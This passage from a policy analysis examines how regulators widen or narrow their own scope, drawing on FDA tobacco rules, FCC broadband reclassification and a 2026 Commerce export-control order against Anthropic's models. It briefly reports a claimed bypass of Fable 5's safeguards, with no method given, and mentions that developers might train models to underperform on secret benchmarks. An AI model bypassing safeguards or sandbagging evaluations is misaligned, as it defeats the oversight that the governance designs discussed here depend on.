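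An AI regulator might therefore find it easier to defend an order that brings one dangerous model into its scope than a rule that changes the threshold for everyone. The evidence is weak, because many of the orders in the sample were routine decisions about immigration, labor disputes or government benefits. An order covering a leading company's newest model would be much more controversial.

### Writing a scope power that survives

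Congress can avoid many of these problems by expressly stating what the agency may change. If it writes a threshold into the law, it should say that the number is a starting point that an official may replace by rule. The table applies the Court's decisions to several possible clauses in a federal AI law.

| What the statute provides | What the agency does | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
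| A threshold of 10^26 operations, with no power to change it | Applies the law from 10^25 | The agency loses |
| Rules for "frontier models", with no definition | Defines them as models above 10^25 | The court chooses the best reading |
| A threshold of 10^26, which an official may raise or lower | Lowers it to 10^25 | The agency probably wins if it explains why |
| A threshold of 10^26, which an official may raise or lower | Replaces compute with test scores | The agency probably loses |
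| "Frontier model", as an official defines it by rule | Replaces compute with test scores | The agency probably wins, unless the court sees a major question |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act resembles the third clause, except that the official could only raise the thresholds. That wording would protect an increase in court but rule out any argument for an implied power to set the thresholds below their original levels. If a later official tried to reverse an increase, a judge would decide whether the bill allowed it, without deferring to the Commerce Department.

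Careful drafting cannot remove all the uncertainty, because lawmakers cannot know which words will become unclear. For example, a law might refer to the compute used to "train" a model, and a later model might keep learning from its users after release, leaving it unclear whether that learning counts as training. Congress could let the agency define every technical term. But the more the agency could change, the more likely a company would be to argue that Congress had not clearly authorized a particular change, or had delegated too much.

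Congress could reduce this risk by listing alternatives to compute, such as test results or number of users, and stating that the agency may switch between them. A court would then have little reason to doubt that Congress expected such a switch, though it might be less willing to accept a measure that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

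## Do regulators expand their reach when they are free to?

Good drafting can protect a scope power in court, but Congress also needs to know how a regulator is likely to use it. The main studies do not show that agencies generally engage in the mission creep that critics of delegation expect, in which an agency gradually extends its work beyond the purpose its statute gave it. The largest study found that the US Interior Department left most of the rulemaking powers it received over four decades unused. But none of the studies measures how often a regulator with power over its own scope uses it to expand that scope, so the case against mission creep is weak too.

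### Budgets and rule counts do not measure scope

People who suspect mission creep often point to an agency's growing budget or staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, looks like a good example. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its positions rose from 403 to 585.

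But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects communications technology from foreign adversaries. Presidents had assigned that work to the bureau by executive order, and Congress funded it. The division that writes export rules and reviews license applications went from 217 positions to 218. Yet the scope of the bureau's export controls grew in that time, because it took over controls on certain firearms from the State Department in 2020. Measuring the bureau's scope by its headcount would miss this expansion.

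Counting rules doesn't measure reach any better, because a rule that exempts half an industry adds one to the count, just like a rule that covers twice as many companies. Every threshold change under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have added a rule while narrowing the law. Yackee and Yackee point out in *From Legislation to Regulation* that counts of entries in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, are also too high because they include notices of hearings and extensions of comment periods.

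An agency can also seem to have left its mission when it has only obeyed Congress. Critics have faulted the SEC, the securities regulator, for enforcing a law against bribing foreign officials, although Congress gave it that job. Lee observes in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* that statutes rarely define an agency's core mission, so these critics may be judging an agency against a purpose that appears nowhere in the law.

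Political scientists have tried to measure agencies' statutory authority from the text of laws. John Huber and Charles Shipan counted words, on the theory that longer laws leave agencies less discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran also based their discretion scores on the text. Yackee and Yackee object that such measures describe what Congress writes and cannot show what agencies do afterwards.

To test this directly, researchers would have to follow regulators that have explicit power over their own scope. They would record every decision to widen, narrow or keep the scope, and compare each one with the purpose of the law. The comparison would be the hardest part, since people disagree about which models an AI law ought to cover.

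### Reasons to expand and reasons to hold back

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their budgets. A wider scope gives an agency more work, which helps it justify a larger budget. In *Administrative Constitutionalism*, Bernstein (2021) cites Niskanen and related work to predict that agencies with broad autonomy will mostly expand their scope and authority.

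One of Bernstein's own examples shows how the same motive can restrain an agency. The Department of Education and the Federal Housing Administration could have gained authority by insisting that recipients of federal money not discriminate, but that would have risked angering groups whose political support protected the agencies' budgets.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought agencies often care more about autonomy than growth. Lee quotes his remark that an agency "will resist taking on new tasks that seem incompatible with its dominant culture". On this view, a regulator might refuse a wider scope even if Congress offered it.

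*Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State* (Topel, 2023) models an agency whose mission attracts activists who want more regulation. Courts and the other branches of government only partly restrain them, so the agency regulates too much on average. The excess is largest when the social problem is least harmful and when oversight is weak. More precise statutes would reduce it by giving judges clearer guidance and less reason to defer to the agency. The model assumes that activists apply for these jobs, so it is not evidence that they do.

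The economist Clare Leaver has suggested that officials who worry about their careers may distort their decisions to avoid visible public criticism. *Squawking & Capture*, from the think tank Cicero Institute, contrasts this motive with Niskanen's.

Under each theory, a regulator that could lower its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would have a reason to do so and a reason not to.

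| Theory | The regulator lowers the threshold if | It holds back if |
|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's budget-seekers | More covered models would bring more money | Congress would add the work without the money |
| Wilson's guarded agency | The new models need the testing it already does | They would bring unfamiliar work or political trouble |
| Topel's activists | Committed staff dominate and oversight is weak | A court or Congress would probably reverse the change |
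| Leaver's cautious officials | The public would blame it for missing a dangerous model | Complaints from companies would be louder |

Politicians may also want a biased regulator. *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* models politicians who appoint officials with views different from their own because those officials put more effort into gathering information. The politicians then correct for the agency's bias by having its decisions reviewed. A president who wanted an AI regulator to investigate dangerous models thoroughly might accept one that tended to cover too many models.

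### Most of the Interior Department's powers went unused

Yackee and Yackee identified 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Interior Department new power to make rules. The department's work includes public lands, wildlife, mining and Native American affairs. They sorted the laws by whether Congress had ordered a rule, usually with "shall", or had only allowed one, usually with "may". They then matched the rules the department proposed through 1990 to the laws it cited as its authority.

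| What Congress did | Laws | Laws that led to at least one final rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered a rule | 72 | 45 | 63% |
| Allowed a rule | 318 | 115 | 36% |
| All laws | 390 | 160 | 41% |

Some of the later laws might have led to rules after 1990. But when Yackee and Yackee looked only at laws passed by 1980, which gave the department at least ten years to propose a rule, the overall share was still just 42%.

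After adjusting for factors such as a law's length and prominence, Yackee and Yackee estimated that ordering an agency to write a rule raised the chance of one from about 38% to 56%. Deadlines also seemed to help, but the statistical evidence was weaker, and only 27 of the laws contained one. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, note that federal agencies regularly miss the deadlines Congress sets and sometimes never issue the rule.

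The department also moved more slowly when it had a choice. Of the 348 laws that Congress passed from 1950 onward, about half of those that required a rule led to a draft within a year, compared with fewer than a fifth of those that only allowed one. When a rule was optional, the department acted faster if its staffing, workload and experience made rulemaking easier.

A lack of resources probably does not explain everything. The department left some of Congress's orders unmet for 20 years or more while it kept issuing rules that Congress allowed but did not require. Officials may have disliked the policies they neglected, or later members of Congress may have stopped wanting them. The department acted more like an agency that chooses its work, as Wilson describes, than one that takes all the work it can get, as Niskanen does.

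The study cannot rule out mission creep, because it counts a law as used if any final rule cites it. A rule that stretched a wildlife law to cover something Congress never had in mind would still have counted as a response to Congress. About 6% of the proposed rules cited no legal authority, which may have been carelessness or overreach. Yackee and Yackee explicitly left open whether agencies regulate without authorization.

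The study also did not count guidance, and an agency that uses few of its formal powers could still extend its reach through interpretation. It covers only one department, although an unusually varied one.

Congress's control also seems to differ from agency to agency. Yackee and Yackee describe a survey of federal officials by Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin, who found that Congress's influence appeared to vary widely. An average across the government might therefore be a poor guide to any single regulator.

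### The technologies that Commerce was slow to list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. This was an order to widen export controls, since existing lists did not cover these technologies. The new list also mattered for a second 2018 law, on the security risks of foreign investment.

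The department began asking for public comments in November 2018. More than two years later, *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021) found a "significant delay" in forming the list and little clarity about the method. Rafaelof was an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's report concluded that the department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities", according to *US agency not doing its job to halt tech to China’s military* (Free Malaysia Today, 2021).

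Jeremy Pelter, the acting head of the export bureau, told the commission that September that he took the criticism seriously. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that he was willing to look for ways to go faster, but would not give up working with other countries to publish controls sooner. Controls that only one country imposes can fail if buyers find the same technology elsewhere.

Congress was partly responsible for the delay. The 2018 law required the department to consult the Defense, Energy and State Departments, take public comments, and seek agreement with the international groups that coordinate export controls. Staffing may also have contributed, since the division that writes the rules hardly grew. GAO found in 2025 that the bureau had not carried out a full workforce plan since 2016. By then the bureau had sent Congress ten reports on identifying and controlling these technologies,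 but GAO noted continuing concern about how quickly it could do so.

The bureau now has a division for this work. It uses intelligence and trade data to assess how mature a technology is and whether foreign companies can supply it, according to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*. An AI regulator whose scope is defined by what models can do would need similar information about models, and might take just as long to gather it.

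Yet in June 2026 the same department stretched its existing export controls to act against Anthropic's models. The priorities of the administration in office probably explain more than a general desire for power or a general reluctance to regulate, neither of which fits both episodes. A new president can change those priorities faster than an agency can change its culture.

### What rule drafters report

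Christopher Walker, a law professor, surveyed agency rule drafters in 2013 about how they decide what a statute allows. At the time, courts still deferred to agencies under *Chevron*. *Inside Regulatory Interpretation* (2015) reports that 128 officials, about 31% of those Walker asked, responded to the 195-question survey. All the respondents were career staff.

Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that 94% of the respondents knew of Chevron and 90% used it to interpret statutes. Only 62% knew of the principle that statutes should be read to avoid constitutional problems, and 28% used it. Knowing Chevron could have made drafters bolder, because officials who expect a court to accept any reasonable reading have less reason to choose a cautious one. But drafters could equally have used Chevron to defend a narrow reading, or one that Congress plainly wanted.

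*Loper Bright's Impact*, in Notice & Comment, describes interviews that Daniel Deacon, another law professor, has since conducted with 19 current and former career officials about the end of Chevron. The officials fairly consistently said they had stopped relying on Chevron years before the Supreme Court overruled it. They had instead defended what they considered the best reading of the statute and mentioned deference only as a fallback.

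Some of the lawyers said that losing Chevron deference had affected their discussions with the agency's policymakers. Others were unconcerned because they believed their agency almost always acted under a fairly clear grant of authority. An AI regulator with express power to define "frontier model" would have similarly clear authority. Losing deference would do little to restrain it, so the limits Congress wrote into the power would matter more.

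Ryan Mulvey, lead counsel in the case that ended Chevron, doubts these findings in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Forthcoming ACUS Paper Explores Whether Agency Experts Are “Unbothered” By Loper Bright* (2026). Mulvey objects that 19 interviews are too few to represent the federal bureaucracy and that Deacon ignored the Trump administration's orders to repeal unlawful rules. Officials also have an interest in their agency's authority and may play down a decision that threatens it. Mulvey has an interest on the other side, but the last objection applies to any survey of this kind, because officials who overreach are unlikely to describe it that way.

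### Regulators with more than one job

A regulator that keeps adding tasks may do all of them worse. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, compared US regulators that also have major non-regulatory jobs with other federal agencies. The regulators with both kinds of work scored worse on the White House budget office's ratings of how well programs met their goals.

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling while also promoting energy development and collecting revenue from it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people blamed this combination of roles for lax regulation, and the Interior Department split the agency into three. Carrigan thought this explanation was incomplete because political and public preferences had also shaped the agency's priorities. Dividing related work between agencies can also make it harder to coordinate.

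The study measures performance rather than scope, so it cannot show whether agencies with several jobs are more likely to expand. But it suggests one reason an AI regulator might cover too little. The main federal bills of late 2026 would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose export bureau must already promote American leadership in technology as well as restrict exports. An AI regulator with both aims might hesitate to add a promising American company to its scope. Moving it to a separate agency could reduce that conflict, but might also cut it off from the department's technical staff.

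### How far the evidence applies to AI

An AI regulator would probably be much smaller than the Interior Department, and its scope decisions would compete with its other work. At Interior, each additional rule the department proposed in the year a law passed was associated with about 4% lower odds that the law would ever lead to a rule. Competing work would strain a small office sooner. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would also add dozens of models whose reports the staff would have to read. Without more money, the regulator would have a good reason to leave the threshold alone, even if the evidence favored a change.

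An AI regulator's staff might push the other way. Bernstein's notes cite a study of the federal workplace safety agency by Steven Kelman, who traced the agency's decisions to the protective values of its safety professionals. An AI regulator would hire from a small field in which many people have strong views about catastrophic risk. Other staff might hope to work for the companies they regulate. Nobody knows yet which group would prevail, and that could change with the job market.

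Topel's model predicts less overregulation the worse the underlying problem is. If frontier models could cause a catastrophe, overregulation of AI should therefore be relatively small. If the danger is slight, AI is the kind of field where the model predicts the most overregulation. So people who accept the model but disagree about the risk will also disagree about how the regulator is likely to behave.

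The few decisions so far about the scope of AI regulation have not consistently expanded or narrowed it. The European Commission narrowed its reach when it raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models, while the Commerce Department extended its reach with the order against Anthropic. Both are political bodies with many other responsibilities, so their choices are weak evidence of how a small agency of specialists would act.

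None of the studies discussed here follows a regulator that could set its own numerical threshold, and none covers an AI regulator. They also cannot show whether an agency with the power to widen or narrow its scope is more likely to widen it, so even the direction of the regulator's bias in the delegation model is uncertain. The strongest finding is about inaction, and it comes from a department that mostly dealt with land, wildlife and minerals before 1990.

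California may soon produce better evidence, because researchers will be able to compare the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on SB 53 with what was known about dangerous models at the time. But the department only gives advice and does not have to enforce a wider law or defend it in court, so it might recommend changes it would not make if it had the power.

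## What happened when agencies changed their own reach?

No regulator appears to have used an express power to change an AI law's threshold yet, so the evidence comes from other cases. Congress expressly let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bring new tobacco products into its scope. Courts upheld that power, but the agency took seven years to issue a rule under it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept reinterpreting an unclear phrase until judges stopped it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two AI models offline within hours, using a law that Congress wrote for exports.

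### Tobacco before Congress gave permission

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA regulate products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the agency maintained that this did not include ordinary cigarettes. In August 1996 it changed its position, arguing that new evidence showed manufacturers intended nicotine to cause and sustain addiction. It concluded that nicotine was a drug and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it. The FDA banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising that appealed to young people.

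Tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the FDA. The majority said the Act would have required the FDA to ban cigarettes, because the agency had itself found them dangerous. Yet Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, all assuming that cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority also doubted that Congress would have delegated such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion", reasoning that was an early form of the major questions doctrine. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought cigarettes plainly fell within the Act's wording and its purpose of protecting health.

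The FDA chose fairly mild rules for cigarettes, but they were still struck down. When it claimed that cigarettes were within its scope, it also became bound by every other duty in the Act, including some it did not want to enforce.

### Tobacco after Congress gave permission

Congress responded nine years later with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The Act covers cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, along with any other tobacco product that the agency "by regulation deems" to be covered. This expressly allows the agency to expand its own scope, but only within a category that Congress defined.

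The FDA did not use its new power at first. It tried to regulate e-cigarettes as drug-delivery devices, as it had tried with cigarettes, and the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that approach in December 2010. The agency announced in April 2011 that it would use the new power instead, but did not publish a proposal until April 2014. After receiving about 135,000 comments, it issued the final rule in May 2016, covering e-cigarettes, cigars, pipe tobacco and hookah tobacco. Meanwhile, the share of American high school students who used e-cigarettes rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 16% in 2015, according to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey.

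A trade association and Big Time Vapes, a small Mississippi business, challenged the power itself, arguing that Congress had given the FDA no guidance on which products to add. In *Big Time Vapes, Inc. v. FDA* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit disagreed. It found enough guidance in the Act's stated purposes, which include keeping tobacco away from children, and in its definition of a tobacco product. Congress had also made many of the main decisions itself, such as which products to cover from the start. The judges acknowledged that the Supreme Court might soon tighten the nondelegation doctrine but applied the existing test. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

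On the same reasoning, courts would probably uphold a clause that let an AI regulator extend the statute to more models, as long as the statute defined the general category and the danger. But the FDA still had to justify each product it added. In 2023 a federal judge struck down the rule for premium cigars because the agency had not properly considered evidence about how people smoke them.

Adding e-cigarettes to the FDA's scope also created work that the agency struggled to do. Nearly every e-cigarette on the market now needed FDA authorization. In 2017 the FDA postponed the application deadline to 2022, and in 2019 a judge ruled the delay unlawful. Companies applied to sell millions of products, and the FDA authorized the first e-cigarette in October 2021, more than five years after the rule.

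Some companies avoided FDA regulation by using nicotine made in a laboratory, because the Tobacco Control Act defined a tobacco product as one "made or derived from tobacco". Puff Bar, a brand popular with teenagers, returned to the market in early 2021 with nicotine that it described as tobacco-free. The FDA could not deem such a product covered, because its power extended only to tobacco products. Congress closed the gap in March 2022 by adding products "containing nicotine from any source" to the definition, and the change took effect a month later.

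An AI regulator that could change only a compute threshold would have trouble covering distilled models, which keep a large model's abilities but can be trained with less compute. The FDA had the same problem when Puff Bar switched to nicotine that wasn't made from tobacco.

### Broadband and an unclear phrase

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which carries users' information without changing it, from an "information service", which lets users do things such as store or retrieve information. Telecommunications service providers are common carriers, with duties much like those of a telephone company, while information service providers are exempt from most of them. Congress did not specify which category included broadband internet access, and the FCC has classified it both ways.

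| Year | FCC's classification of broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (for cable broadband) | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | The appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | The same court upheld most of the order in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

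In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), the Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the FCC's reading as reasonable under *Chevron*, without deciding whether it was the best one. That made the later changes possible, because the FCC remained free to choose the opposite reading.

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reclassified broadband companies as common carriers to give a firmer basis to net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. The appeals court in Washington had struck down most of an earlier set of these rules in 2014 because the FCC was treating broadband companies as common carriers without classifying them that way.

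Reclassifying internet providers as common carriers would, by itself, have subjected them to far more than net neutrality rules. The duties of common carriers date from the era of telephone monopolies, and the FCC did not want to apply most of them. In 2015 it used a separate power, expressly granted by Congress, to set aside 27 provisions of the statute and more than 700 regulations. The FDA had no such power in 1996, which is partly why the Supreme Court found its claim of authority over cigarettes so implausible.

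Each of the last three decisions passed three to two along party lines, after a new president's appointees had taken control of the commission, so changes in technology do not explain this sequence very well. The FCC had to publish a proposal and take comments each time, but that did little to slow it. Each change took between six and nine months from proposal to final vote.

The Sixth Circuit ended the cycle by setting aside the FCC's latest order before it took effect. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, two months after the order, so the judges decided for themselves what the statute meant. They concluded that broadband providers offer an information service. Supporters of net neutrality decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, and a future FCC will probably need a new law to reclassify broadband again.

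States had already filled part of the gap. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington rejected the FCC's attempt to block all such state laws, so the agency could not give up its own authority over broadband and then stop states from using theirs.

If a federal AI law left "frontier model" undefined, the first appeals court to interpret the phrase might fix its meaning for years, even though the right definition changes with the technology.

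### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days' access to certain frontier models before public release. Axios reported that President Trump delayed it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

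Executive Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Officials had until August 1 to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to be covered. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency makes this decision after consulting other officials.

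This gives the director very wide power over scope. A capability benchmark does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient, and the director can change the threshold without publishing it or taking comments first. But outsiders cannot check an unpublished threshold. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and poor at hacking could fall outside the regulator's scope.

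The framework's duties looked light. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. The section on the framework also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer limits only the use of that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from restricting a model some other way.

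### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. On June 12 it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), the company now needed a license to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

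Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without notice and comment. According to Just Security, the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Those letters concerned dealings with specific buyers, but Lutnick's applied to foreigners in general.

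Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the department cited. The first regulates exports for military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, so it fits badly with an order that also covered users from allied countries. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It comes from the 2018 law under which the department had failed for years to produce a list of such technologies.

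Four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed that law's requirements for consultation and public notice. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no review by other agencies was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

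### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legal force depended on whether a person who uses an AI model receives an export. Fable's weights stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled, and users saw only the model's answers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses borders as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

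Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department's 2016 guidance distinguishes potential access to technology from a release that reveals it. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote access.

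The government had at least two possible replies. First, it could have argued that foreign laboratories can distill a model through ordinary access, which may eventually transfer much of what it can do. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat releasing a finished program as releasing its source code just because someone could laboriously reconstruct the code. Second, it could have argued that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning every use only if the model's safeguards do not work.

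Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, while *Harvard Law Review* called it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the case lost most of its urgency when the government lifted the controls a week later.

### The government's reasons

The letter to Anthropic contained no specific reason for the restrictions, but David Sacks, by then a former White House official, gave one publicly. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

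Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and had found that other public models could discover them too. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

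Kessler told the House committee in July that the action was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and attributed the technical assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department did not publish that assessment. After the dispute, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that, according to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If that is right, the case for an emergency ban looks weak, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing the findings that way.

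Critics also suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that one judge permanently blocked part of that action in August for violating the company's constitutional rights, while an appeals court upheld another part in September. These rulings do not show why the Commerce Department acted in June, but retaliation was harder to rule out because the department did not explain its reasons.

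### Licensing without a statute

The government eased the restrictions in steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed trusted partners listed in an annex to a new letter to use Mythos 5. In the letter he also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His explanation leaves it unclear what standard the model had met.

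OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as that letter but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad release on July 8. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing, because officials now decide when a company may release its best model and who gets it first. The R Street Institute, which usually favors free markets, reached a similar conclusion about the Anthropic order, calling it the "mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

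No law requires a company to submit a model for approval, and OpenAI agreed to the government's request. But Kessler's testimony supports the critics. S&P Global reported that when he was asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he pointed to the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models from companies that bypass the order's process. Developers that have seen Anthropic's models go offline may feel they have to follow that process.

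Few of the critics deny that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute. The critics object that Congress never chose the standard or gave companies a way to contest the decision. The exclusivity clause in the July FRONTIER Act would have largely ruled out a repeat by making one statute the only route for such orders.

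The voluntary framework remained secret after officials completed it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in early August the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it but open-source developers mostly had not.

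Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the text, the list of trusted partners and the government's legal reasoning. On October 30 officials withheld all 30 records they had found, a total of 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The records included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Officials could have good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, since developers might train models to underperform on them. That reason does not obviously apply to the procedure for deciding which models are covered, or to the legal authority behind it.

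### Speed, durability, openness and fit

| | FDA and e-cigarettes | FCC and broadband | Commerce and two AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Express grant | Unclear phrase | Law written for exports |
| Speed | Seven years from the statute to the rule | Six to nine months for each recent change | Within hours |
| Durability | In force since 2016, except for premium cigars | Three reversals, then a court ruling | 18 days |
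| Openness | Published proposal and reasons | Published proposal and reasons | Private letter |
| Fit to the risk | Missed synthetic nicotine | Brought in duties the FCC then had to remove | Cut off allies and Americans along with adversaries |

Three cases chosen for their differences cannot show how often each kind of power succeeds. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the legal power. The FDA may have been slow because of its culture or workload, and another agency with the same power might have needed one year. Famous disputes are a biased sample, since an agency that adjusts its scope without a lawsuit rarely attracts attention.

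These cases can still disprove some simple claims. The FDA had an express power to change its reach and still took seven years, so such a power does not guarantee speed. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell threefold a year, the right threshold would fall by a factor of almost 2,200 in that time. The FCC moved faster through the same basic procedure, so notice and comment cannot explain all of the FDA's delay.

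The FCC's open process did not make its decisions last, either. Its 2017 proposal drew about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Publishing a proposal gave opponents a record to use in court, but it could not settle the political disagreement over whether broadband companies should be common carriers. AI thresholds could change back and forth in the same way if the two parties disagree about the danger. The FDA's rule has lasted longer partly because Congress had already decided that tobacco products needed regulation, so the agency had a smaller question to decide.

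The Commerce Department's export controls ended quickly, but their influence may last longer. Anthropic accepted commitments about future releases, and OpenAI held back a model without being ordered to. Courts had little chance to correct any of this, although they can sometimes act quickly. In the supply chain dispute, a judge temporarily blocked part of the Pentagon's action 17 days after Anthropic sued, about as long as the export controls lasted.

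The speed would have been valuable if Fable had really given attackers a new capability, because a rulemaking would have been too slow to stop them. But export law was poorly suited to targeting the danger. It let officials restrict users by nationality, which in principle did not stop American criminals and in practice shut out everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries, who could have used the models to find weaknesses before attackers did.

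## Which rulemaking designs let scope change quickly and openly?

The FDA extended its scope openly but took seven years, while the Commerce Department acted within hours by private letter. Several designs fall between these extremes, and the fastest let an agency act first but require a fuller public decision later. An agency using one of these could probably bring a newly dangerous model into scope in two or three months, while an ordinary federal rule would take about a year even at a fast agency.

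### The ordinary timetable

The measured length of a rulemaking depends on which step is counted as the start. In 2009 GAO, Congress's auditor, studied 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO's averages by agency were about one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half for the EPA, and seven for the FDA, according to a letter from Towns (2009), a member of Congress, to the White House budget director.

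The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell measured only the time from a published proposal to a final rule. The Commerce Department was the fastest cabinet department, averaging 175 days, while the EPA averaged 517 and the Justice Department 642. These figures are nearly two decades old and cover different rules from GAO's, but the two sets of figures together suggest that much of the delay comes before an agency publishes anything.

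Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, explains why that early stage lasts so long. An agency needs a lot of information to justify a rule, so it waits while a new technology's effects are uncertain. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains political influence. By the time the agency can defend a rule, companies are much better able to resist it.

For significant rules, the agency must also send its drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House. O'Connell reports that in 2007 agencies published economically significant proposals an average of 71 days after OIRA received them. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors less regulation, puts a typical review at about two and a half months. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) calculated that formal review took only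 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules in selected years from 2002 to 2012, though it had no data on other delays that White House oversight may cause.

Congress could once avoid this step by giving the work to an independent agency. Since February 2025 those agencies have also had to submit their rules, according to the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

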